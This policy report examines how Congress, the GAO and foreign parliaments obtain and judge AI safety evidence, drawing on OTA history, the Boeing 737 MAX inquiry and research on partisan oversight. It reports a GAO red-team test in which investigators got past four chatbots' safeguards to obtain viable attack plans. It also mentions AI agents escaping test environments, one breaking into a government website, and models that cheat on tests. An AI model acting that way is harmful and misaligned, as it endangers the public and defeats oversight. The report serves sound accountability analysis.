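The GAO is larger, with more than 3,000 employees, and in 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team. The GAO says the team briefs committees, answers specific questions and advises on bills. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity* describes a study, begun in May 2026, of how AI affects both cyberattacks and defences against them. Most of the GAO's technology assessments draw on documents and interviews. For a 2024 study of how companies develop generative AI, it relied on interviews with eight developers, Biometric Update reported. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn what companies say they do, but not to verify it.

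Fellows provide some of the technical expertise that Congress lacks. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and the TechCongress programme has placed technologists there since 2016. They are often the only people in an office who have trained a model or run an experiment. Most leave after a year or so, and their pay comes from outside Congress. Politico reported in 2023 that money from companies including Google and Microsoft supported AI fellows in Senate offices, and that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI risk, supported others. A committee should know who funds a fellow, though the funding doesn't make the fellow's reading of a test wrong.

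### The office that Congress closed

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an office dedicated to judging technical evidence, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It had fewer than 200 staff and brought in outside specialists for each study. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board and approved the studies.

OTA sometimes contradicted the executive branch about its own systems. In 1988 it studied the software for President Reagan's proposed missile shield, which nobody could test under real conditions. It concluded that the shield would have a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Congress would face a similar problem today in judging a company's claim that its safeguards would hold against an attack nobody has tried yet.

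Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they started with Congress. They cut House committee staff by about a third and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $20 million a year. Critics said OTA duplicated the work of the GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies. They also complained that its reports often took two years, and members had to vote sooner. Some thought it leaned towards the Democrats.

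The complaint about speed was fair, and it would be more serious for AI because a two-year study of a particular model would probably appear after the developer had replaced it. The charge of duplication was weaker, because the other bodies didn't combine technical specialists with a bipartisan board that members controlled. The savings were tiny relative to a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion.

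Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. House Democrats tried in 2019, but the Senate did not agree. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, in a review Congress requested, recommended strengthening the GAO and the Research Service instead. A revived OTA could usefully study slow-moving questions, such as what a developer should have to show before others believe its safety test results.

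The GAO is also vulnerable to budget cuts. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting its funding by about half, though Congress eventually kept it roughly level.

### Whom committees hear from

Members also learn from witnesses, whom the committees choose. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled records of 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, or about ten per hearing. They found that some types of witness provide more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which ones they invite.

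Maher and colleagues (2020) counted social scientists' testimony from 1946 to 2016 and found that economists appeared far more often than other social scientists and that witnesses increasingly represented think tanks. Neither team measured whether members understood the testimony or changed their minds because of it, and data that ends in 2018 can't settle who dominates hearings on AI. But the research is a good reason not to assume that a panel of experts is a fair sample of expert opinion.

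House rules require non-government witnesses to disclose relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not money from companies. An AI evaluator could therefore testify about a developer without disclosing computing credits it had received from that developer, though a committee chair can ask for this information.

### The GAO's covert tests

Senator Hassan requested the GAO's audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee. GAO policy gives equal priority to requests from chairs and ranking members, so requesting an audit is one of the few strong tools that don't depend on holding the majority. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

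Investigators used survey and web traffic data to pick the four products. MeriTalk (2026) reported that they randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about damage to the electrical grid. They then checked the results through research, site visits and interviews with experts.

All four products triggered safeguards, such as refusals or account suspensions, but investigators got past them each time and obtained usable information from every product in less than 12 hours. The GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable" and did not disclose the prompts, the methods, or which product produced which plan. One product proposed a date that didn't match the intended event, and others produced inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*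 (2026).

The companies raised several objections, some of them strong. Anthropic said the GAO had not measured "uplift", meaning how much the AI adds to what a person could do without it. OpenAI said the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from what investigators already knew or found elsewhere. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the GAO had used paid US accounts, which it treats as less risky than free or foreign ones. This explains the company's policy but is not very reassuring, because an attacker could also pay for an account. All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

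Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reported that Anthropic also said it could not verify the GAO's findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them. Members of Congress had made much the same complaint about Anthropic's own accounts of its incidents. The GAO has good reason not to publish its prompts, but it could show them privately to the company whose safeguards failed.

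The GAO agreed that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between products. Even if the four tests had been a random sample of attempts, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. The tests do establish that the safeguards could fail, since one success is enough to show that.

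The GAO's tests can't establish how much the AI helped. The GAO told Anthropic that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. But in its website summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, the GAO claimed that the products had put together viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The "hours" came from its tests, though it seems to have had no comparison group for the "weeks or months".

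Hassan went further, saying that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. But the GAO's investigators had combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience. The GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. An untrained attacker might take longer or fail.

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its policies, though nobody has independently verified the review. If both figures describe the same set of responses, as seems likely, fewer than 1% broke the company's rules. This result is more worrying than OpenAI may have intended, because investigators still got what they wanted. OpenAI also reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which refused more of them, including those behind the three bad responses. But rerunning a fixed list of old requests is an easier test than facing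 a person who adapts to each refusal.

### What it means to commission evidence

The GAO obtained this evidence without a subpoena or a company's permission. Its staff chose the scenarios and saw the answers as they came, and no developer could veto the text of its report. METR also ran its own tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and had far better access to the model than the GAO did, but OpenAI could block any conclusions that depended on non-public information.

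But covert testing reveals little about what happens inside a company. Investigators couldn't tell why two companies had removed parts of their chat histories, which might have been a safety measure or an error. To find out, they would have needed the companies' internal records, and the GAO has no general right to demand those from private businesses.

The GAO has a legal right to most federal agencies' records, and a 2017 law confirmed that it can sue for them. A committee could therefore ask the GAO to audit CAISI's testing, including how often the centre's results changed before officials saw them. The right is weaker for intelligence work, so the NSA's files would be harder to get.

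Republicans also commission evidence. In March 2026 Representative August Pfluger, who chairs a House counterterrorism subcommittee, asked the GAO how extremists' use of AI had changed terrorism and the government's efforts to prevent it. Pfluger (2026) also asked how agencies work with technology companies to limit such use. The GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk that it was waiting for staff to finish other work, a delay that is easier to fix than a year in court.

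The most useful next study would be controlled. The GAO, or a laboratory it hired, could give one group of volunteers an AI product and another group only ordinary internet searches, then set both a harmless task that requires similar skills. Graders would score the results without knowing who had used AI. This would address Anthropic's main objection, but it would cost more and take longer, and the models might change before the GAO published.

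### The Boeing 737 MAX investigation

The House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX is the fullest example of a congressional committee working through technical evidence held by a manufacturer and its regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published its findings in September 2020. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts the report's length at 245 pages.

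The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe but delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Both 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), this went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. In both crashes that sensor failed, MCAS activated, and the pilots could not counteract it.

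Staff of the House Transportation Committee collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and conducted about two dozen formal interviews. The majority's staff wrote the final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Their most damaging technical finding was easy to understand. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this result. A member of Congress doesn't need to know how MCAS works to see that the pilot took more than twice as long as the guidance assumed, or to ask why Boeing didn't report it.

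Staff also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of respondents who did checks on the FAA's behalf reported potential "undue pressure". They obtained a risk analysis from the FAA, made after the first crash, which estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

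In December 2020, a separate investigation by the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing officials had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Because test results could mislead even with the regulator present, a committee has good reason to ask how a test was run as well as what the score was.

The same month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The act also gives the FAA more control over which company employees can do checks on its behalf, and penalises supervisors who interfere with them. Boeing still had safety problems afterwards. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, though the cause was a manufacturing fault, not a design flaw like MCAS.

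### Where the comparison fails

The House staff could draw on other people's expertise to interpret the crashes. Accident investigators had the flight recorders, an international panel of aviation regulators had reviewed the certification, and Boeing's own engineers had put their doubts in writing. The best equivalent for the Hugging Face incident is a six-day review whose scope OpenAI helped to set.

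Aviation also had rules to compare the evidence with. The ten-second result was damning because the government had already settled on four seconds. No similar legal standard limits how often an AI agent may leave its test environment, so a committee that learned the exact rate would still have to argue about whether it was too high. Boeing also had a duty to disclose because it could not sell a new aircraft without the FAA's approval, whereas AI developers have no such duty under a voluntary testing framework.

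The cause of the crashes was also easier to trace, because engineers could follow a wrong sensor reading through the software to the movement of the tail. With AI agents, investigators can often determine what happened but not why, and running the agent again may produce a different result.

An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so an 18-month investigation could still help fix the 737 MAX. AI models are replaced much sooner. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, less than three months after METR published its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A committee that spends 18 months on one model will probably finish after most customers have stopped using it. It would do better to investigate how a company sets up its tests and how staff respond to alerts, because those practices are likely to outlast the model.

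## How does party shape what Congress investigates and believes?

A committee with enough technical staff can still miss important evidence if its chair doesn't want to ask for it or its members interpret it to suit their party. The research is strongest on what committees ask for. In recent decades, Congress has investigated the executive branch much more when the president belongs to the other party. Party probably also affects how members interpret the evidence they receive, though no published study appears to have tested this with AI safety evidence. Members' positions on AI followed party only loosely in the autumn of 2026, but could follow it more closely after the Democratic takeover in January.

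### Waiting for an alarm

In the early 1980s many scholars complained that Congress neglected oversight. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that Congress did oversee agencies, but mostly in a way those scholars hadn't noticed. They compared routine monitoring to a police patrol, in which a committee inspects samples of an agency's work to look for problems. They compared the alternative to a fire alarm, in which Congress gives citizens, companies and interest groups ways to complain and acts when one of them does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress prefer fire alarms because members waste little time on matters that bother nobody and get credit for helping whoever complained.

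Most AI oversight in 2026 began after someone outside Congress raised an alarm. Hugging Face reported a break-in, and outside researchers found agents' posts on an abandoned website. The Straits Times reported that Jacob Coxon quit the industry in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The GAO's covert test of four chatbots came closest to looking for problems before anyone reported them.

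Alarms work well when people know they have been harmed. A farmer who loses a subsidy can call his representative. But when an AI agent leaves its test environment and damages nothing outside the company, only the company's staff can complain, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements. If California's complaint is right, about two-thirds of the incidents OpenAI acknowledged to the state set off no public alarm.

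Someone in Congress also has to act on a warning. Usually only a committee chair can, so the response depends heavily on which party controls the chamber.

### Who investigates whom

From 1898 to 2014, Congress consistently investigated the executive branch more under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress. The difference was largest when the parties were far apart. The political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found this by studying investigations that took up nearly 12,000 days of hearings, and summarised their findings for Good Authority, a political science site for general readers.

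In the middle of the 20th century, when the parties overlapped more, committee chairs sometimes investigated presidents of their own party. J. William Fulbright, for example, challenged President Johnson, a fellow Democrat, over the war in Vietnam. Kriner and Schickler say that in polarised periods like the present one, the president's party has almost no incentive to investigate him.

One reason party affects what Congress investigates is that investigations can lower the president's approval rating. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) identified 3,507 hearings between 1953 and 2006 that alleged misconduct in the executive branch, and compared the number of hearing days each month with presidential approval. Unpopular presidents attract more investigations, which could make the correlation misleading. To isolate the effect of hearings, they used the number of days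 Congress was in session, which affects how many hearings it can hold but shouldn't affect approval directly. They estimated that going from no hearing days in a month to 20 lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points.

The effect accumulates because, in the model, 86% of a month's drop carried over into the next month. Three straight months with 20 hearing days each would therefore lower a president's approval by about 6.5 points, though few Congresses have kept up that pace.

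Kriner and Schickler also ran an experiment in April 2011 with 1,167 American adults, who read a mock news story about new greenhouse gas rules under President Obama. In the control group, 48% approved of Obama's performance. Approval was 5.5 points lower among people who read that a Republican House committee was investigating whether his administration had abused its powers, and 8 points lower among those who read the same about a Democratic Senate committee. When the story instead attributed the accusation to "some political observers", approval was 47%.

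An investigation by the president's own party may therefore damage him most, which would give that party an extra reason to avoid one. The evidence for this is weaker than for the general effect of investigations. The difference between the two committees was only borderline significant, and the participants were younger and less Republican than the country.

The House seems more partisan in its investigations than the Senate. LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) describes Parker and Dull's study of investigations from 1947 to 2004, which found that divided government and polarisation led to more frequent and longer investigations in the House but not in the Senate. But electoral pressure affects senators too. According to *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, the Senate became much more inclined to investigate under divided government after the 17th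 Amendment (1913) let voters choose senators directly.

MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that unified government can bring bursts of oversight when it follows divided government. They argue that committees also have policy reasons to watch agencies, even when the president is from their own party.

### What to expect in 2027

The closest precedent for 2027 is 2019–20, when Democrats ran the House and Trump was president. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, compared it with 2021–22, when Democrats still ran the House but Joe Biden was president for most of the period. House committees held 405 hearings on the executive branch in the first period and 323 in the second. They also sent about three times as many letters about it in the first period, partly because the pandemic made hearings difficult in 2020.

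Brookings' *House oversight of the executive branch* gives figures for each committee over the first 18 months of each Congress. The table covers committees that could seek AI safety evidence and shows the share of their hearings and letters that concerned the executive branch.

| House committee | 2019–20, Republican president | 2021–22, Democratic president |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 40.2% | 22.0% |
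| Energy and Commerce | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Intelligence | 64.9% | 33.3% |
| Judiciary | 61.7% | 28.6% |
| Oversight | 60.8% | 40.5% |
| Foreign Affairs | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| Homeland Security | 36.9% | 43.4% |
| Armed Services | 18.4% | 32.1% |
| Median of all 20 committees studied | 36.9% | 24.9% |

If 2027 resembles 2019, the Science Committee will press CAISI much harder than it would under a Democratic president, and the Intelligence Committee will do the same with the NSA. But the Homeland Security and Armed Services committees showed the opposite pattern, so party isn't the only influence. Comparing two Congresses also can't separate the effect of party from that of other events in those years, such as the attack on the Capitol.

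More requests may not produce much more evidence. Agency officials made up 43% of witnesses at House oversight hearings in 2019–20 and 51% in 2021–22, and several officials refused to appear in the earlier period. Reynolds and Maehr also cite research showing that when a committee has few staff, divided government makes little difference to how many hearings it holds. To examine CAISI's tests, a committee will therefore need enough staff as well as a motive.

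AI will also have to compete with other subjects for attention. Morrison Foerster expects affordability, federal power and civil liberties, alleged corruption, and national security to drive the Democrats' investigations, with AI involved in all four. In exit polls, about nine in ten voters called corruption a major factor in their vote. A committee chair would gain far more politically from asking whether a chipmaker received favours from the Commerce Department than from asking how the department's testers score a model that cheats, even though the second answer might tell Congress more about the dangers of AI.

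In a 2016 paper for Brookings, Paul Light studied 100 major investigations of executive branch failures between 1945 and 2012. He concluded that divided government doesn't prevent good investigations and isn't the main cause of bad ones.

The election result gives Democrats a reason to keep Republicans involved. With 56 Senate seats and at least 258 in the House, Democrats can outvote Republicans on every committee and issue subpoenas without them. But passing a law over Trump's veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 32 Republican representatives. Trump's message on election night was "VETO", according to Morrison Foerster. Democrats can probably investigate AI companies on their own for two years, but any permanent duty to disclose safety evidence will need Republican votes or the president's signature.

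### Why companies make easier targets

Investigating a company hurts the president's party less than investigating the president. In Kriner and Schickler's data, only hearings that alleged executive misconduct reduced the president's approval. The 9,761 hearings that oversaw the executive branch without alleging misconduct had no measurable effect. The researchers didn't study hearings on companies, but a hearing on how OpenAI ran its tests accuses the administration of even less, so it should do the president little harm while still giving the committee chair publicity.

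In 2021–22, Democrats behaved as this would predict. The House Energy and Commerce Committee sharply reduced the share of its work that concerned the executive branch but demanded information from four makers of vaping and nicotine products. The Oversight Committee wrote to four social media companies about preserving evidence of atrocities in Ukraine.

Republicans followed a similar pattern in 2026. Hawley investigated OpenAI and Scott attacked Nvidia's chief executive, while Republican letters to the administration mostly offered support and advice. There is no public sign that a Republican chair demanded CAISI's unpublished test results.

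A company is a riskier target for members of the president's party when he has tied himself to its industry. Trump sees AI as an engine for the stock market, the Associated Press reported, and he personally signed the September accord with six technology executives. The inquiry into Nvidia soon led to questions about the Commerce Department. A Republican who finds that an AI developer misled the government would also have to ask why the government didn't notice.

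### Reading numbers that contradict your views

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested how well politicians read figures that contradict their views, which bears on how members of both parties might read the same test results. They invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey in late 2014, and 954 responded. They first asked the councillors whether public or private organisations deliver public services better, a long-running argument in Danish politics. They then showed them made-up figures and asked which of two organisations performed better.

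In one version, one school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The first has more satisfied parents, but the second is better because 84% of its parents are satisfied, compared with 77% at the first (the article gives 75%). Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, while others saw one labelled public and the other private.

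With neutral labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors chose correctly, and their political views made no significant difference. With the public and private labels, 84% to 98% chose correctly when the answer suited their views, but only 38% to 61% did when it conflicted most with them. A version about road maintenance gave similar results, though one of the four comparisons in the two experiments was not statistically significant.

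Members of Congress could easily make the same mistake with AI test results. If one company reports 30 failures in 10,000 runs and another reports 5 in 500, the first has more failures but a much lower failure rate, 0.3% against 1%. A member who already distrusts the first company might look only at its 30 failures and not work out the rate.

In another experiment, the researchers showed councillors one, three or five rows of results on patients' recovery, all pointing to the same provider. The councillors' prior views mattered more when they saw five rows, although the researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the bias.

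The published estimates suggest a milder effect than "politicians doubling down", as this result has become known. When the private provider was better, extra evidence mostly helped the people who already agreed with it. Among the strongest supporters of private services, the estimated share of correct answers rose from about 77% with one row of evidence to 92% with five. Among the strongest supporters of public services, it fell from about 50% to 42%, a drop that may be due to chance. When the public provider was better, adding rows made no significant difference to the bias.

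The study surveyed Danish councillors, who are mostly part-time local politicians, online about invented figures, with no advisers and nothing at stake. Members of Congress, by contrast, have staff who can do the arithmetic. The study also measured whether politicians could read the figures, not how they would vote. It still gives good reason to worry about AI evidence, because its figures had one right answer and most AI evidence doesn't. A motivated reader could choose the most convenient of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol without making any error in arithmetic.

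A representative sample of Danish citizens was about as biased as the councillors. A later article, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, reports that politicians resist attempts to correct the bias more than the public does. But two of the Danish researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few politicians can stay credible if they deny unambiguous evidence for years.

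A committee could take an easy precaution based on the neutral labels by having staff from both parties agree on what a test result means before they learn which company made the model or which agency tested it. This would work for benchmark scores but not for something like the Hugging Face incident, which everyone would recognise.

### Which science each party cites

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, a much larger study from 2025, covers Congress itself. Furnas, LaPira and Wang matched the research cited in 49,345 committee reports and hearing documents from 1995 to 2021 with a database of scientific papers. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee changed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times over the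 next two years.

The parties also cited mostly different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the papers appeared in documents from both parties, about half of what the researchers would expect if party made no difference. Many papers were cited only once, so they could not have appeared in both parties' documents. But among papers that congressional committees cited at least twice, the overlap was still only 31%, compared with an expected 59%.

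Different priorities explain some of the partisan gap in which research gets cited. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, cited more research on guns and abortion under Democrats and more on opioids and insurance costs under Republicans. But the gap remained between documents with nearly identical titles. In one such pair, two think tank documents on the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them and had only one in common.

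Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. The share who trusted them completely was 44% among Democrats and 10% among Republicans.

As its authors acknowledge, the study doesn't show that Republicans use less evidence overall. It also doesn't show that they read papers less accurately. Scientists are mostly Democrats, and may study questions that interest Democratic politicians more. Citation counts also don't separate which evidence people choose from how they interpret it. Many of the citations come from witnesses' written statements, and the chair has the most say over who testifies. A Republican chair who invites an executive and a Democratic chair who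 invites a professor will end up with different citations even if both understand the subject equally well.

A follow-up, Furnas and Wang's *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (2026), gives some reason to think that AI could still escape this pattern. It examined the research that both parties cite, in Congress and in think tanks, which made up 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science*. Furnas told Northwestern that the more political a topic is, the more partisan the science seems to be. The parties cite more of the same research on tax policy, where they have different goals but both want to get the economics right, than on race or gender.

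AI safety currently looks more like tax policy. Hawley, a Republican, and Casar, a Democrat, drew similar conclusions about OpenAI from the same few documents, though they had little other evidence to choose from.

### Where members stood in the autumn of 2026

The party leaders were further apart than their members. On 14 September Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", The Straits Times reported. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that he called fears about AI a "hoax" in a post the same day. Speaker Johnson was more measured, telling CNN that lawmakers shouldn't panic, that emergency regulation would mean losing "the race to China", and that Congress should meet with AI executives instead. Schumer accused the administration of looking the other way, and Jeffries promised to make AI a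 priority.

Several Republicans disagreed with Johnson. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI. Gold reported Todd Young's warning that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids. Hawley was already investigating OpenAI. Three Republicans and seven Democrats wrote to Johnson and Jeffries that week asking for immediate legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. They said Congress couldn't rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes, and the House left a day early for a recess that ran through the election.

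The founding membership of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a rough measure of how much party matters. Smalley reported that 7 of the 26 founders were Republicans. Republicans held about half the House at the time, so if party made no difference, about 13 founders would have been Republicans, and the chance of 7 or fewer would have been under 2%. Party therefore seems to matter, but the founders aren't a random sample, because members who start a caucus recruit people they know. A quarter is also a substantial share for a cause that the president had dismissed as a hoax.

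Democrats are divided over how strictly to regulate AI. Bernie Sanders, who votes with them, wants to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced systems. Others favour safety reviews or mandatory reports of catastrophic risks. By early December several bills and drafts were circulating, some of them bipartisan, but the Associated Press found no consensus on what a final law should contain.

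There are good reasons for Johnson's caution. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the Chinese government, which Congress can't question at all, might build the most capable systems first. A hastily written law could also lock in today's mistakes or favor the largest companies. But these reasons apply more to regulation than to asking companies for their records.

Sanders can point out that many experts say nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. If they are right, a test that reveals the danger might come too late. Supporters of narrower duties can answer that a ban would be hard to define and harder to verify abroad, and that reports and independent tests would give Congress the evidence to decide whether a ban is needed.

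Republicans can want scrutiny without accepting either Democratic position. Conservatives who distrust large technology companies have reason to doubt the companies' accounts of their own accidents, and those who worry about national security have reason to ask whether the companies can control their models.

### China and campaign money

Competition with China makes members of both parties want to know about chip smuggling and stolen model weights, which is probably why Scott and Warren could attack Nvidia together. It also makes some members reluctant to publicise the failures of American models. A committee may therefore find it easier to get votes for a subpoena about Chinese theft of model weights than for one about OpenAI's test environments, though both concern how well a company controls its models.

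Campaign money from AI groups also goes to candidates of both parties. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network of political committees called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It backs candidates of either party who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of either party who favour safeguards. A newer group, Irreplaceable, began a seven-figure campaign in December for a halt to all frontier AI development, according to the Associated Press.

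Spending on this scale could make a member cautious about criticising any large AI company. It would be hard to prove that the money changed a committee's decision, because donors usually choose candidates who already agree with them. Both big groups support Republicans and Democrats, so their money gives neither party a clear reason to adopt a single position.

Voters haven't divided neatly by party either. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, a share too large to come from one party's supporters alone. In the exit polls, 57% of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. According to the caucus's own press release, 43% of voters trust neither party to manage AI. Members can still take a position without contradicting their voters, but either party could also claim the issue.

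### Signs that positions are hardening

The change of control could make AI a more conventional partisan issue. A Republican who questioned OpenAI in 2026 was challenging a company, but in 2027 Democratic chairs will be asking about the Trump administration's tests, its unpublished framework and its dealings with Nvidia. Republicans may defend the president by playing down the risks of AI. Democrats could make this more likely by treating every AI question as part of a corruption inquiry.

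Votes on subpoenas will be the clearest early sign. If Republicans support subpoenas to AI companies but oppose those to CAISSI, they are probably protecting the president, as Kriner and Schickler's research predicts for either party. If they oppose both, their position on AI has probably changed. Another useful sign will be whether Hawley keeps asking for answers to his 16 questions once he is in the minority, or drops them.

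Committee reports will show whether the parties disagree about facts as well as policy. The majority and minority on a committee can agree, for example, that AI agents escaped 80 times and still differ over whether that calls for a law. It would be much more worrying if they published different numbers, or cited entirely different experts on whether any agents had escaped.

Researchers could also use the Danish design to test congressional staff. All staff would see the same AI test results, but some would see neutral labels and others the name of a company or an administration. If Republican and Democratic staff interpreted the neutral version similarly but the labelled version differently, the problem would be party rather than a lack of technical skill.

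If Democrats win the presidency in 2028, they too will have to decide whether to investigate a president of their own party. Reynolds and Maehr compared two Congresses in which the same party ran the House, and found that the share of House committee letters about the executive branch fell from 63% in the first to 32% in the second. A Democratic chair who demands CAISI's results from Trump in 2027 may be much less eager to demand them from a Democratic president in 2029.

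## How do other legislatures obtain such evidence?

Party control affects many foreign legislatures even more directly than it affects Congress, because the government in a parliamentary system normally controls the majority. These legislatures also have little power over companies based in the United States. Even so, an Australian committee questioned a senior OpenAI executive in public less than two weeks after the country learned that one of the company's agents had broken into a government website. OpenAI is not known to have testified publicly before any congressional committee about the incidents of 2026.

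| Body | Power to compel | Access to secrets | Technical help | Independence from the governing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Intelligence agencies must answer unless a minister refuses; no power over companies | High | Small staff | Prime minister nominates members, who choose their chair |
| UK select committees | Can summon people and papers, but penalties have fallen out of use | Whatever ministers agree to share | Advisers hired for an inquiry, and a parliamentary science office | MPs elect most Commons chairs by secret ballot |
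| Australia's joint committee on AI | Can summon people in Australia; Parliament can fine or jail them | Whatever ministers agree to share | Committee staff and a parliamentary library | Governing-party chair, opposition co-chair |
| European Parliament | Can question the European Commission; cannot force companies to testify | Negotiated case by case | Research service and a science panel | No government depends on its majority |
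| New York City Council | Can subpoena on city matters | None | Council staff | Voters elect it separately from the mayor |

### Britain's intelligence committee

The closest British equivalent of the congressional intelligence committees is the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it has nine members drawn from both chambers of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each chamber approves its own members.

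An agency must give the ISC the information it asks for unless a secretary of state decides otherwise. Under the Act, the minister can withhold information that he or she considers too sensitive, on national security grounds, to show even this committee. The minister can also withhold anything that he or she would think it proper to keep from an ordinary select committee, and this ground isn't limited to national security. The ISC has no power under the Act to overrule the minister. The prime minister can also cut passages from the ISC's reports that would harm the agencies' work, though the report must state that something has been removed.

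In 2018 the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) abandoned an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question officers who had been involved. It published what it had found by then. The Senate staff who studied CIA detention also could not conduct interviews, but they had millions of pages of documents to work from.

Governing-party members can still defy the prime minister. In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling to chair Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won the post with opposition votes, and the party expelled him from its parliamentary group. Days later the ISC published a report on Russian interference that had been awaiting publication since the previous October.

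The ISC probably does not oversee Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. The Senate Intelligence Committee has a similar gap in its oversight of CAISI. Outside the three agencies, the ISC oversees only the activities listed in a memorandum agreed with the prime minister, and AISI belongs to an ordinary department. Ministers previously refused to let the ISC oversee a unit that screens foreign takeovers for security risks, because the unit was part of the business department.

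### Summonses without much force

Select committees of the House of Commons can "send for persons, papers and records", but the House last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned a non-member in 1880. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the main campaign to leave the European Union, refused to testify to a committee investigating disinformation. The Commons formally admonished him in April 2019, but three months later he became the new prime minister's chief adviser.

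The power works better on someone who is in Britain. In November 2018 the same committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had refused to appear, but Ted Kramer, whose company was suing Facebook and had copies, was visiting London. The Commons sent an official to his hotel and warned him of fines and imprisonment. He handed over the documents, and the committee published about 250 pages. A committee could therefore put more pressure on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than on OpenAI's managers in San Francisco.

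### What Parliament gets from the AI Security Institute

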